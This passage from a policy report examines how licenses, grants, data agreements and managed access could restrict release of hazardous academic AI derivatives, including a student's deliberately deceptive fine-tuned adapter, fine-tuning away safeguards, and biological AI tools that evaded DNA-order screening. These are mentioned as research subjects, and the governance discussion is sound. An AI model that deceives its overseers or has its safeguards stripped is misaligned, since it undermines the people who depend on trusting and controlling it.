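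NIH presented its rules on models as temporary. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published that May, asked how researchers could prevent leaks without holding back innovation. In December, NIH (2025) proposed more uniform requirements for data about human participants and revisions to its genomic data policy. A good reason to reconsider the ban on keeping models is that nobody can use a deleted model to check a team's results.

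### PhysioNet's controlled release of clinical models

PhysioNet, a website for medical research data, lets researchers share a model without making it public. It distributes MIMIC, a large collection of hospital records with patients' identities removed, to credentialed researchers who have accepted a data use agreement. Under MIMIC's guidelines, researchers should treat any model derived from the records as containing sensitive information. If they share the model, they should do so on PhysioNet under the agreement that covers the source data.

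Anyone who wants the model must therefore first qualify for access to the data. Researchers have released clinical language models on these terms. For a model organism, releasing it this way would be more useful than deleting it when the project ends, because other groups could still test their methods on it.

The guidelines say what researchers "should" do with models, which is softer than NIH's wording, but the agreement on the data is firm. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) explains that users may not share the data with third parties, including by sending them to an online AI service. PhysioNet strongly recommends running language models locally and holds researchers responsible for complying.

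That advice steers medical researchers toward models they can download, such as Llama. A clinical adapter can easily be subject to both Meta's license and PhysioNet's rules. Meta's license would allow the researcher to post the adapter publicly with the right label, but PhysioNet's guidelines would restrict sharing to credentialed users.

The guidelines would also apply to a deliberately biased clinical model, like the one Wang and colleagues built, if someone trained it on MIMIC records. They would apply because of the patient records, not the bias, so an equally biased model trained on invented patients would fall outside them.

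### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3, developed by Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. Its code is licensed under Apache 2.0, according to the documentation in Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* repository. But the code can't make predictions without the model weights, and Google decides who receives them.

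To get the AlphaFold 3 weights, a researcher completes Google DeepMind's request form, giving an organizational email address, a Google account and the name, country and website of a noncommercial organization. Universities, nonprofits, research institutes, and educational, journalism and government bodies qualify. Google grants access at its sole discretion and aims to respond within two to three business days. Recipients may not publish the weights or share them outside their organization, and nobody may use a copy that didn't come directly from Google.

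Each file of weights contains an identifier specific to one request. Google also keeps records of requests and downloads to investigate violations. If the weights appeared on a public site, Google could probably tell whose copy had leaked, unless that person had found and removed the identifier. The original recipient therefore has good reason to be careful, although a stranger who downloaded the leaked file might have no contract with Google.

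Recipients may publish and adapt AlphaFold 3's predictions if they mark any changes and pass on Google's terms for outputs. They may not use the predictions to train a similar structure-prediction model. This rule and the limit to noncommercial users look more like product protection than safety measures, since Google Cloud's *AlphaFold 3* page offers the model for commercial use, including drug discovery.

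Google's terms have changed how universities store the AlphaFold 3 weights. Harvard Medical School keeps a copy on its cluster with Google's permission, and HMS Research Computing's *Using AlphaFold 3 on O2* explains that only users who attest to the terms can open it. The Ohio Supercomputer Center stopped keeping a central copy "due to the Terms of Use", according to its *AlphaFold 3* page, and users now have to get their own. Arizona State University gives the same explanation in *Alphafold 3 Usage on Sol*.

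Boston University likewise requires a personal copy for each user. Google's form includes a question about whether applicants intend to give other researchers in their organization access, for example on a shared cluster, and the university tells its users to answer no. The question suggests that Google would consider central copies. The universities may have interpreted the terms differently, or some may have decided that checking every user was too much work.

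Harvard's arrangement seems safer than Boston University's for a hazardous model because Harvard's staff have one copy to protect and can remove a user's access when that person leaves. At Boston University, every user has a copy of about one gigabyte in a home or project directory. This links each copy to a person, but it relies on many people to set the permissions correctly.

Google made the opposite choice about sharing for AlphaGenome, a model that interprets how DNA sequences regulate genes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) let researchers distribute the weights and modified versions, even publicly, if they include the terms and mark their changes. When they share privately, the recipient must be a noncommercial organization. If Google terminates a researcher's rights, the researcher must immediately delete every copy of the weights, the outputs and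 all derivatives, including other models trained to imitate AlphaGenome.

The AlphaGenome terms also address some weaknesses of ordinary model licenses. Users confirm that they have explicit or implicit authority to accept the terms for their organization. Google reserves the right to seek an injunction without proving actual damages, and either side has at least two years to sue after it discovers, or should have discovered, a breach. These clauses would help Google, but a court could still refuse the injunction, and a student's confirmation wouldn't by itself bind the university.

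### Material transfer agreements

Biologists had to decide who controls a derivative long before anyone shared model weights, because many of the samples they exchange can reproduce. A material transfer agreement is a contract for supplying a sample, such as a cell line or a virus, from one laboratory to another. NIH's *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995) is a standard version intended to save public and nonprofit organizations from negotiating each transfer separately.

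An institution signs the master agreement once, and the scientists then sign a short letter for each sample. If the receiving scientist can't bind the institution, one of its officials must sign as well. NIH explained that an institution that isn't a party to the agreement might not be bound by it. When a student accepts Meta's click-through license, it is similarly unclear whether the institution is bound.

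The agreement sorts whatever the recipient makes into categories:

| Category | Biological example | Owner | Who may receive it | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progeny | A cell descended from the supplied cells, without modification | The provider | The receiving scientist's own team; anyone else must ask the provider | An exact copy of the base model |
| Unmodified derivative | A protein produced by the supplied DNA | The provider | The same people as for progeny | Arguably, text the base model generates |
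| Modification | A new substance that contains the supplied material | The recipient, except for the supplied material inside it | Nonprofits, for research and teaching, under an equally protective agreement | A merged model |
| Other substance made by using the material | A substance that contains none of the supplied material | The recipient | Anyone | An adapter |

The recipient may use the sample only in the named scientist's laboratory and needs the provider's written consent to pass it to another group in the same institution. A model license with this condition would forbid keeping the base model in a folder that the whole department could open.

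When the research ends, the recipient must stop using the sample and, if the provider asks, return or destroy it. The recipient can either destroy a modification or keep following the agreement's terms on it. Those terms therefore last as long as the recipient keeps the modification, longer than most grant conditions that might apply to a stored model.

The agreement also can't be used to prevent or delay publication of results, but a scientist who publishes a paper still has to refer requests for the original sample to the provider. The student could similarly publish the paper and handle requests for the adapter one at a time.

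The categories would do little to control the adapter. It contains none of the base model's weights, so it would count as another substance made by using the material, and the student could give it to anyone. A merged model with exactly the same behavior would count as a modification and carry restrictions. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect the provider's property, but the adapter and the merged model are equally hazardous in the hands of anyone who already has Llama.

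The analogy between physical samples and model weights is weaker for property rights. The provider of a sample owns it and can generally demand it back, even from someone who never signed a contract. If copyright doesn't protect weights, their developer has only a contract, which doesn't bind people who aren't party to it.

A biological sample is also harder to copy than an adapter. Growing cells takes equipment, skill and time, and the 1995 agreement requires the provider to supply other scientists only while stocks last. A student can copy an adapter in seconds, so returning the file works only if the student also deletes every other copy. A dishonest biologist could keep a vial, but couldn't send it to thousands of people overnight, as a student could with an adapter.

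The agreement also terminates if the material becomes generally available from third parties, for example through a catalog or public depository. The recipient then has to follow only the least restrictive terms on which those sources supply it. A model that anyone can download is already generally available. If laboratories exchanged Llama 3.3 under this agreement, the agreement would end almost immediately, and the student would have to follow only the terms that came with the download.

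### US policy on dangerous biology

In May 2024 the US government issued a single policy on research that could be misused to cause serious harm and on pathogens that researchers might make more capable of causing a pandemic. Separate policies had previously covered the two, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The 2024 policy also encouraged institutions to oversee computer-based research that might produce a model capable of helping someone design a dangerous biological agent, but did not require them to.

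The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 120 days to revise or replace it. The deadline passed without a new policy, as Reason (2025) reported that September.

The office approved a replacement policy on July 20, 2026, according to the federal health preparedness agency ASPR's page, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The new policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous by enhancing its properties. It also introduces stronger review and reporting requirements for all life sciences research, according to NIH's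 *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

The penalties are much heavier than anything in a model license. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the policy, reports that violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from new federal life sciences grants for up to five years. Institutions must identify potentially dangerous projects and assess their risks and benefits before applying for funding. An independent board, rather than the funding agency as before, then reviews any project that might involve dangerous gain-of-function research.

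Even some supporters of tighter rules think the policy is too vague. In the same account, Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, says it could turn out too lax or too strict. About half of the 40 projects the government suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. A university that tried to define hazardous models would face a similar difficulty and have less experience to draw on.

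The policy probably doesn't bind a model itself. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reported that the policy calls for monitoring AI's dangers but not for banning its use in hazardous biological projects. The definition of gain-of-function research supports this reading, because weights aren't a biological agent, and training or posting them doesn't enhance one.

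If a federally funded laboratory used a model's suggestions to make a virus more transmissible, the funding ban would apply to the experiment, but whoever trained the model could keep distributing it. Reviewers might still ask about a model that was part of a larger biology project, and an agency could then attach a condition to the grant. The student's deceptive adapter has nothing to do with biology, so nobody would review it under this policy.

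### Applying these controls to a downloadable base model

The rules that do restrict who can hold a model or sample depend on a gatekeeper with something scarce, a promise made before the gatekeeper hands it over, and a limited group of recipients:

| Arrangement | What the gatekeeper holds | Who makes the promise | Who may have the resulting model or the supplied material |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH genomic data | Genetic and health data | The researcher and the institution | Approved Users on the project, until it closes |
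| PhysioNet | Patients' records | The researcher | Credentialed users |
| AlphaFold 3 | The model's weights | The researcher, for a noncommercial organization | People in that organization |
| Material transfer agreement | A biological sample | The institution and the scientist | The scientist's team |

The institution doesn't always sign separately, but someone identifiable always makes a promise, and the gatekeeper can refuse to supply data to anyone who won't. NIH has a further advantage because a researcher who breaks the rules may need more data from it later.

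Llama 3.3 lacks most of these features. Almost anyone can get it by clicking to accept the license, and the student's university probably hasn't promised anything. Meta could tighten its terms for future downloads, but copies already in circulation would remain usable. The student could also switch to a permissively licensed model.

The student's adapter, by contrast, exists in few copies when training finishes. If the university controls all of them, it can control who gets access. It could keep the file on a secured server, put a different identifier in each copy, as Google does, and require other universities to sign an agreement and list the people who may open the file. The agreement would have to name adapters explicitly, since the categories in the 1995 agreement would let recipients pass them on freely.

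How long this works depends on how easily others can recreate the adapter, as other developers did with Alpaca. If the student publishes the training documents and code, another group can train a similar adapter on its own copy of Llama without signing anything. NIH's position is stronger because other groups can't recreate thousands of people's genomes from a paper's description of its methods.

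The fund and the supercomputer's operator also control scarce resources before training begins, and either could require a signed storage agreement as a condition of support. But training one adapter is cheap, so a student who disliked the condition could probably rent processors instead. Avoiding the condition would be much harder if the dangerous ability came from data that only one institution held, such as unpublished experiments on pathogens. The institution could then insist on NIH's terms for any model trained on the data, even if the researcher had downloaded the base model for free.

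## Arguments for and against conditions on releasing hazardous derivatives

New release conditions make sense for a small group of academic models, mainly those whose danger comes from something other people can't easily get, such as unpublished data. They make little sense for the student's deceptive adapter, which other groups could reproduce. A rule that separates the two is difficult to write and would depend on researchers reporting honestly what they have made.

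The case for new conditions rests on four premises:

1. Some academic derivatives are dangerous enough to restrict.
2. A funder, a computing host or a licensor can learn about them before release.
3. A condition would change what researchers do.
4. Legitimate research would lose less than the public would gain.

Restricting a particular model is worthwhile only if all four hold for it.

### Does one more dangerous model matter?

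*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives good reasons for concern. With enough data, people can fine-tune away any open model's safeguards and add harmful abilities. Copies spread quickly, and nobody can recall them.

The same paper reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. Anyone who wants a model that doesn't refuse requests can download one today, so releasing another from a university would change little.

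The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. Suppose a serious harm of size H has probability p₁ if the team releases its model and p₀ if it doesn't. The release adds (p₁ − p₀) × H to the expected harm. If people can easily get an equivalent model elsewhere, p₀ is almost as high as p₁, and the added risk is small even when H is very large.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compares OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with open and closed models that people could already use. OpenAI's researchers gave the difference more weight than in the company's earlier releases because it could do so little after releasing the weights.

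*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. But it finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what already exists. So when a researcher says that anyone could have made a model, usually nobody has tested that claim. A comparison on release day also can't show what later users will do, since they may fine-tune the model further.

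If a derivative with a dangerous new ability is withheld, ordinary open models may catch up within months. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the general gap at under a year. That could be long enough to fix the software flaws a model exploits, but such a short delay is a poor argument for a permanent ban.

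Marginal risk is a less useful guide to accidents. A clinic that installs a biased model by mistake isn't looking for one, so it makes no difference that other biased models exist. However, a clear warning and a name that discloses the bias would prevent many such accidents and would burden researchers much less than a restriction.

So the first premise holds mainly for derivatives that depend on something scarce. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) treats new experimental data as one reason to rate a tool as riskier. It was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Even in biology, a trigger could be fairly narrow, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found misuse potential in 23% of high-performing biological AI tools. The student's adapter uses invented documents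 and a public method, and 56 comparable *AuditBench* models are already available.

### Can anyone spot the hazard in time?

Licensors usually learn about a derivative only after its release, if at all. Funders and computing hosts read applications beforehand, but their reviewers may not recognize a hazard, and researchers' own assessments can be very brief.

*C3P* (2026), a paper on a model of bacterial gene regulation, includes a completed checklist with a question about whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. The checklist guidelines give usage rules or restricted access as examples. The researchers answered that the question didn't apply because their data and models "do not have a high risk for misuse". They may well be right, but they gave no further justification, so a reviewer couldn't tell from that answer how carefully they had considered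 the risk.

Carter and Butchello say that properly assessing the risk of a biological tool takes knowledge of how people develop weapons, where they get stuck and what other resources they could use. Many developers don't have that expertise. In the paper's six case studies, organizations often judged the risk case by case with little guidance. Reviewers of computing applications probably wouldn't do much better; in one UK call, they were other applicants.

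Model organisms are easier for a funder to assess in advance, because a student who sets out to build a deceptive model can say so in the proposal. The funder then only has to judge how much the hazard matters.

Some projects become hazardous after reviewers approve them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites studies in which even benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behavior in models that had been relatively safe. A team might also find, months into the work, that a method it developed on harmless examples works on dangerous ones.

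The AI Safety Fund anticipated this by requiring a procedure for unexpected findings. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* more specifically suggests that developers repeat the relevant tests after a material change in training data, training methods, architecture, the model's use of tools or the form of release. A university that asks for a declaration when training begins could have the team update it after any such change. Funders such as ARIA could ask for the update in the regular reports they already require.

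A funder that asks a team to declare hazards would depend on the team's honesty. A student with a paper deadline has a reason not to report a problem that could delay publication, so the university should answer reports quickly and not treat them as admissions of wrongdoing. Even an honest declaration would only reveal hazards that the team had noticed.

### Would researchers simply go elsewhere?

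A student can easily avoid a condition that covers only one base model or one machine by switching to a permissively licensed model or renting processors.

A grant condition is harder to avoid if it covers every model the project produces, because it still applies when a student changes both the base model and the machine. To avoid it, the team would have to find another funder, which is much harder when the grant pays several people's salaries than when it pays for one training run.

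Funders can make switching funders less attractive by setting similar conditions. The Bio Funders Compact asks funders of biology to consider biosecurity, and NTI's *Responsible Development & Dissemination of AIxBio Models* treats model sharing as a key part of biosecurity. Funders can also reward compliance. Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who host their models under suitable access controls.

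Some researchers already accept limits on what they release. In a study published in *Science*, a team tested whether biological AI tools could disguise genetic sequences from DNA suppliers' screening. It judged that some of its tools and data could help people evade screening. Microsoft and a biosecurity organization, IBBIS, then announced tiered access to those materials. This shows that a leading journal will publish work whose materials aren't all public. But the team chose the limits itself, so this case isn't good evidence of how a reluctant group would respond to a rule.

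A grant condition would mostly affect well-meaning researchers who might otherwise copy a dangerous model to a laptop or post it with their other materials when their paper appears. Established groups often take such conditions seriously, as Stanford's Alpaca team did. A grant condition won't stop someone who wants to cause harm, because that person doesn't need a grant.

### What would legitimate research lose?

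*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) reports that conditions on AI models have already deterred some safety research. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws before somebody malicious does. Companies' usage policies typically forbid jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which red-teamers have to produce. The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had demonstrated what the artist called a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator.

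Longpre and colleagues say that researchers respond by choosing less sensitive topics or by showing their findings only to close contacts, which makes the work harder to replicate. They drew these observations from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that the sample left out people whom the policies had deterred altogether. The paper therefore makes a convincing case that the problem exists, but it can't show how much research has been lost.

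It also found that a lot of red-teaming used Llama, because researchers could download the model and test it without risking their accounts. New conditions on derivatives could create some of the same uncertainty around models that researchers had chosen for the freedom they offered. Replication would also suffer, because checks like Wang and colleagues' depend on released files.

However, a condition on release does less harm than a condition on testing. A student who has to ask before posting the weights can still train the model, test it and publish the paper. The burden falls mostly on other groups that want the weights, and it is small if they can get them quickly on request. That burden seems justified for a dangerous model trained on scarce data, but almost any delay in releasing the student's adapter would do more harm than good.

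### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith:

- Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue researchers who follow its rules for reporting flaws, and it would waive any terms that forbid their work.
- Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalize their accounts. It would also offer independent review of research proposals, an appeals process and reinstatement after a mistaken suspension.

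In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and avoid harming users or invading their privacy. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection.

Under the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, the company could not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith. When they wrote, Meta and Anthropic had safe harbors that covered only traditional security flaws and gave the company "final and sole discretion" over what counted as good faith. The proposal would let universities or a body such as NAIRR approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues admit that this would work poorly if companies picked only a few partners or excluded their critics.

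OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's policy brief on the proposal, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reports that none of the seven developers in the study offered comprehensive protection. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then presented the idea to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security researchers but has not done the same for AI safety research.

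Companies have since adopted parts of the proposal. The Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) found that Anthropic and OpenAI gave safety researchers free model credits, typically worth up to $1,000, but still applied their standard usage policies. A researcher could therefore receive credits without knowing whether those policies allowed a jailbreak.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) checked whether 13 companies disclose their policy on suing good-faith evaluators. This was one of seven indicators on monitoring after release, and the companies' average score across the seven was 43%. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all seven, so none of them had disclosed such a policy. Because the indicator measures only disclosure, a company could meet it by publishing a policy that is unfriendly to evaluators.

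In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that helps organizations find security flaws, published a standard text for organizations to adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor (HackerOne, 2026). Adopters agree not to take legal action against good-faith researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if a third party brings a claim. CyberScoop reported that adopters can advertise their commitment with a banner on their HackerOne profile. HackerOne didn't name any adopters in its announcement.

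Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must normally let qualified outside evaluators assess their models for the most serious risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says this includes access to models' internal workings. The code helps evaluators whom a company has chosen, but a doctoral student with an idea would still need permission.

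None of these measures clearly protects someone who makes a derivative. HackerOne's text covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, which may not include a downloaded copy of Llama, let alone a researcher's adapter. A safe harbor for testing also doesn't settle whether the researcher may share the tested model.

Meta could write a safe harbor that waives its ban on removing safety measures for researchers who store the resulting model securely and share it only under agreed rules. Researchers would then know in advance what they could do, without emailing Meta about each project. They would also have a reason to report what they were making, which a bare prohibition doesn't give them.

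### Managed access for biological AI tools

Managed access means giving a tool only to people who meet certain criteria. Carter and Butchello developed their version through interviews and a workshop with biosecurity experts, tool developers and funders. It sets stricter criteria for riskier tools, and looser ones for people who use a tool on someone else's server without receiving its weights:

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
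|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a virus used in gene therapy | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, if a specific project needs it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

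The argument for hosting a hazardous derivative instead of releasing its weights is that someone with the full weights can remove safeguards and pass copies on, while a host can monitor use and refuse requests. Hosting can also help legitimate users who don't have powerful computers or much technical skill.

The checks become stricter as the risk increases. At level 2, an institutional email address might be enough. At level 4, the developer would look at grant documents or evidence of institutional oversight and might contact a second person at the institution. The license should forbid onward sharing at levels 3 and 4, and Carter and Butchello suggest a signature instead of a click.

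Several interviewees had doubts. Small laboratories would struggle to pay for hosting, lawyers and staff to check users. Scientists abroad might not trust a platform run by the US government, and one interviewee said some might fear funding cuts or intimidation if they had to identify themselves. Checks on users' legitimacy also tend to favor people at rich, established institutions, especially over those in poorer countries. And many journals and funders require open release.

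Carter and Butchello want funders to pay for shared platforms and standard licenses, and developers to accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for access. This would address the complaint about cost if funders agreed to pay, but only part of the complaint about fairness, because somebody would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar group is legitimate.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) also favor checking users, through a three-tier system modeled on banks' rules against money laundering. They argue that filters and output screening are poorly suited to biology because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do. If they are right, looser criteria for hosted tools are harder to justify, since a host may not recognize a dangerous request.

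Another option is to control the data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares the NTI framework with a proposal in *Science* for governing biological data and treats the two as complementary. Data controls, such as NIH's rules on genomic models, suit derivatives whose danger depends on scarce data.

Some of these ideas are moving into practice. CEPI, an international funder of vaccine development, plans risk-based access to the data and AI tools on its own platform. NTI's next steps are to define the risk levels more clearly and build a demonstration platform, according to Jaime Yassif.

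Managed access would suit model organisms less well. A group that wants to question a deceptive model can use a hosted version, but many detection methods read the model's internal state, which usually requires the weights. Restricting an adapter's weights would also achieve little if the student had published the code and training data.

### What a workable clause would contain

A funder could borrow from both the AI Safety Fund's risk plans and managed access. In plain words, a grant clause might read:

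1. The project's leader must report a model to the university if it could help someone cause serious harm that models already available wouldn't make as easy. The leader must also report a model that could seriously hurt people who used it without knowing about its bad property. The leader must check this at the start, after any major change to the training, and before anyone shares the model.
2. The university must keep every copy of a reported model on encrypted storage that only named people can open. This includes adapters, intermediate versions and backups. People who leave the project must delete their copies unless the university approves them as recipients.
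3. Before release, an expert from outside the project must review the model within 30 days. The university then decides whether to release it openly, share it with selected groups or keep it private, and explains its decision in writing. The team may publish its paper in the meantime.
4. If the university shares the model with selected groups, it must keep a list of them. Each institution must first sign an agreement to follow the same storage rules and not to pass the model on.
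5. These duties continue after the award ends, for as long as anyone covered by them has a copy. They stop if the university finds that equally dangerous models are generally available.

The student's adapter probably wouldn't trigger the clause, because it gives nobody a new way to cause harm and its strange behavior is unlikely to injure an unsuspecting user. A biased clinical model might trigger it, and the reviewer could then recommend release with a prominent warning. A model trained on unpublished software flaws to attack hospital networks would clearly trigger it, and the university should probably keep that model private at least until the flaws are fixed. In that case, the paper shouldn't disclose the flaws either.

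The 30-day limit is somewhat arbitrary, but without a limit, a slow committee could effectively ban a release by delaying its review. The university makes the decision because a US university could lose its fundamental research exclusion if a funder had a veto. The university's lawyers should still check how the recipient list affects that exclusion.

Each source of conditions could carry some parts of the clause better than others:

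| Part | Grant | Computing allocation | Model license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard trigger | Can cover any model the project makes | Can ask in the application | Can require a report, as AI2 does |
| Storage standard | Can cover every copy the university holds | Works well on the operator's own machine | Could add one, but the developer can't inspect copies |
| Review before release | Can require the university to arrange one | Can ask for proof before awarding more time | Can offer a safe harbor to those who hold one |
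| Recipient list | Can require the university to keep one | Can limit access to project members | Can require recipients to accept the same terms |
| Survival after the award | Works if the agreement says so | Weak once the files have left | Can last as long as someone holds the model, if enforceable |

The grant terms should set out the main duties. The compute operator can protect the model during training and should ask the same question about hazards as the funder, so that the two don't receive different answers. The model developer could support both by offering a safe harbor to researchers who comply.

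A funder could enforce the clause by holding back the final payment until the university had accounted for every copy. The grant's budget should cover the storage and the outside expert's time, because a university that had to pay for them itself would have a reason to decide that very few of its models were hazardous.
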